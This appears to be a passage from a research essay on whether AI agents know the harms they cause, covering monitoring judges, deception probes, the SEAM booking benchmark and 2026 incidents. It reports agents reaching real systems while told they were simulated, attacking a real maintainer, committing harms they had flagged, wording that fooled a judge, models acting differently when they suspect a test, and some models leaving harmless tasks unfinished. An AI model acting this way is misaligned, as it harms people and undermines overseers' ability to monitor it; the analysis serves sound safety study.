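What an agent writes can also mislead people about what it did. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave one AI judge the record of an agent's commands and messages, and gave a second judge access to the files and settings the agent had left behind. Of 127 actual harms, both judges caught 66, the first alone caught another 10, and the second alone caught another 33. In a small experiment, the researchers left the agent's harmful action unchanged but added wording that presented it as authorised. The first judge then caught 1 of 6 cases, down from 4, though six cases are too few to be conclusive. The second judge caught all 6 with or without the added wording.

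Activations are harder for a model to disguise. Researchers use labelled examples to train a probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to tell one kind of example from another. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used a probe to distinguish honest from deceptive responses by Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

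For example, if one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine.

These figures are also measurements on a sample. AJPF can show that an agent never holds a given belief in any run, because the programmer has defined exactly what holding that belief means. A probe finds a pattern that accompanied deception in examples researchers collected, usually by instructing or tempting a model to deceive. In a new situation, the same pattern may mean something else, or the model may deceive without it, so testing cannot establish that the probe is right on every input.

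An engineer could still build a shield that blocks an action whenever the probe's reading is above some threshold, and prove that the shield always works. The proof would show only that the shield responds correctly to the reading. Naming that reading "believes this is harmful" would be one of McDermott's wishful mnemonics unless there were evidence that the probe detects such a belief.

### Agents that flag a harm and commit it

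Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session's page lists the hot tub temperature as 40 °C. According to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, and the request is innocent.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues built 600 office tasks like this one for *SEAM* (2026) and gave them to 11 AI models that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The general-purpose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others caused the harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before acting. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the danger, the rate fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though most of them also left many of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished.

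The study is valuable here because it looked for knowledge of the harm in several ways:

| Where the researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Answers when they showed a reasoning model the same pages and asked whether to proceed | "Stop" for 90% to 97% of harmful tasks, and for 9% to 15% of harmless ones |
| Reasoning written during runs that ended in harm | The model had stated the conflict in 50% to 87% of them |
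| Answers on the last page before confirming, with the warning fact on that site's own record | "Stop" for 29% to 45% of harmful tasks |
| The same, with the warning fact in an email read earlier | "Stop" for 2% to 14% |

These would all be the same question for a BDI agent, because a belief stays in the store until the program removes it, but here the answers differ widely. A model that answers correctly when it sees all the pages at once has the general knowledge it needs, but it may not have combined the facts when it clicked "confirm".

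The written reasoning is better evidence, since the model produced it during the run. In one case a model wrote that a scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, and then booked it. A person who did that would have trouble denying that they knew of the danger. But Zhou and colleagues warn that the text may not reflect what drives the action. Their set-up also dropped the model's earlier reasoning and kept only the latest three screenshots. A model could therefore write down the danger on one page and, a few pages later, no longer have that note or the email that prompted it.

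So the study shows that information about the harm was present at some point in many of these runs and often did not affect the outcome. It gives little reason to think that the models wanted to hurt anyone, because models that neglect what they read on a screen will neglect warnings too. In a comparison where a page showed a spending limit instead of a safety limit, one of the DeepSeek models broke the limit in more than 90% of runs.

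A rule enforcer could block these bookings only if someone had written a rule for each danger. A verified BDI agent with a rule against confirming any booking it believed was "dangerous for this person" would not make them, provided that something reliably produced that belief. Language models are good at producing it when asked.

### When a model has been told that nothing is real

Two investigations in 2026 examined real incidents in which the model's beliefs about its situation matter. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had gained access to outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings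 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

If the models believed what they had been told, the rule against knowingly choosing harm would have permitted their actions, just as it permits the robot with the dirty camera to push through the doorway. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, whether they were reckless or only negligent depends on whether they were aware of the risk. A record of what a model saw and wrote can show that it had the evidence, but not how much weight the evidence carried inside the model, which is what separates recklessness from negligence. A stricter rule, allowing an agent to act only if it believes no real system is affected, would have depended on the same mistaken belief.

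The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, went further by replaying a scenario and changing what it told the model. In the original test that July, Claude Mythos 5 had acted against a real software project and its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

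This resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention. If the model had attacked because it believed the target was fictional, and had accepted the correction, the attacks should have become rarer. They did not, so either that belief was not the reason or the model did not accept the correction. The replays do not show which explanation is correct. The difference matters for blame because, under the first explanation, the model may have attacked knowing that the target was real.

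Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said they were being tested. If they attacked less because they suspected a test, they might attack more often in a situation they took to be real.
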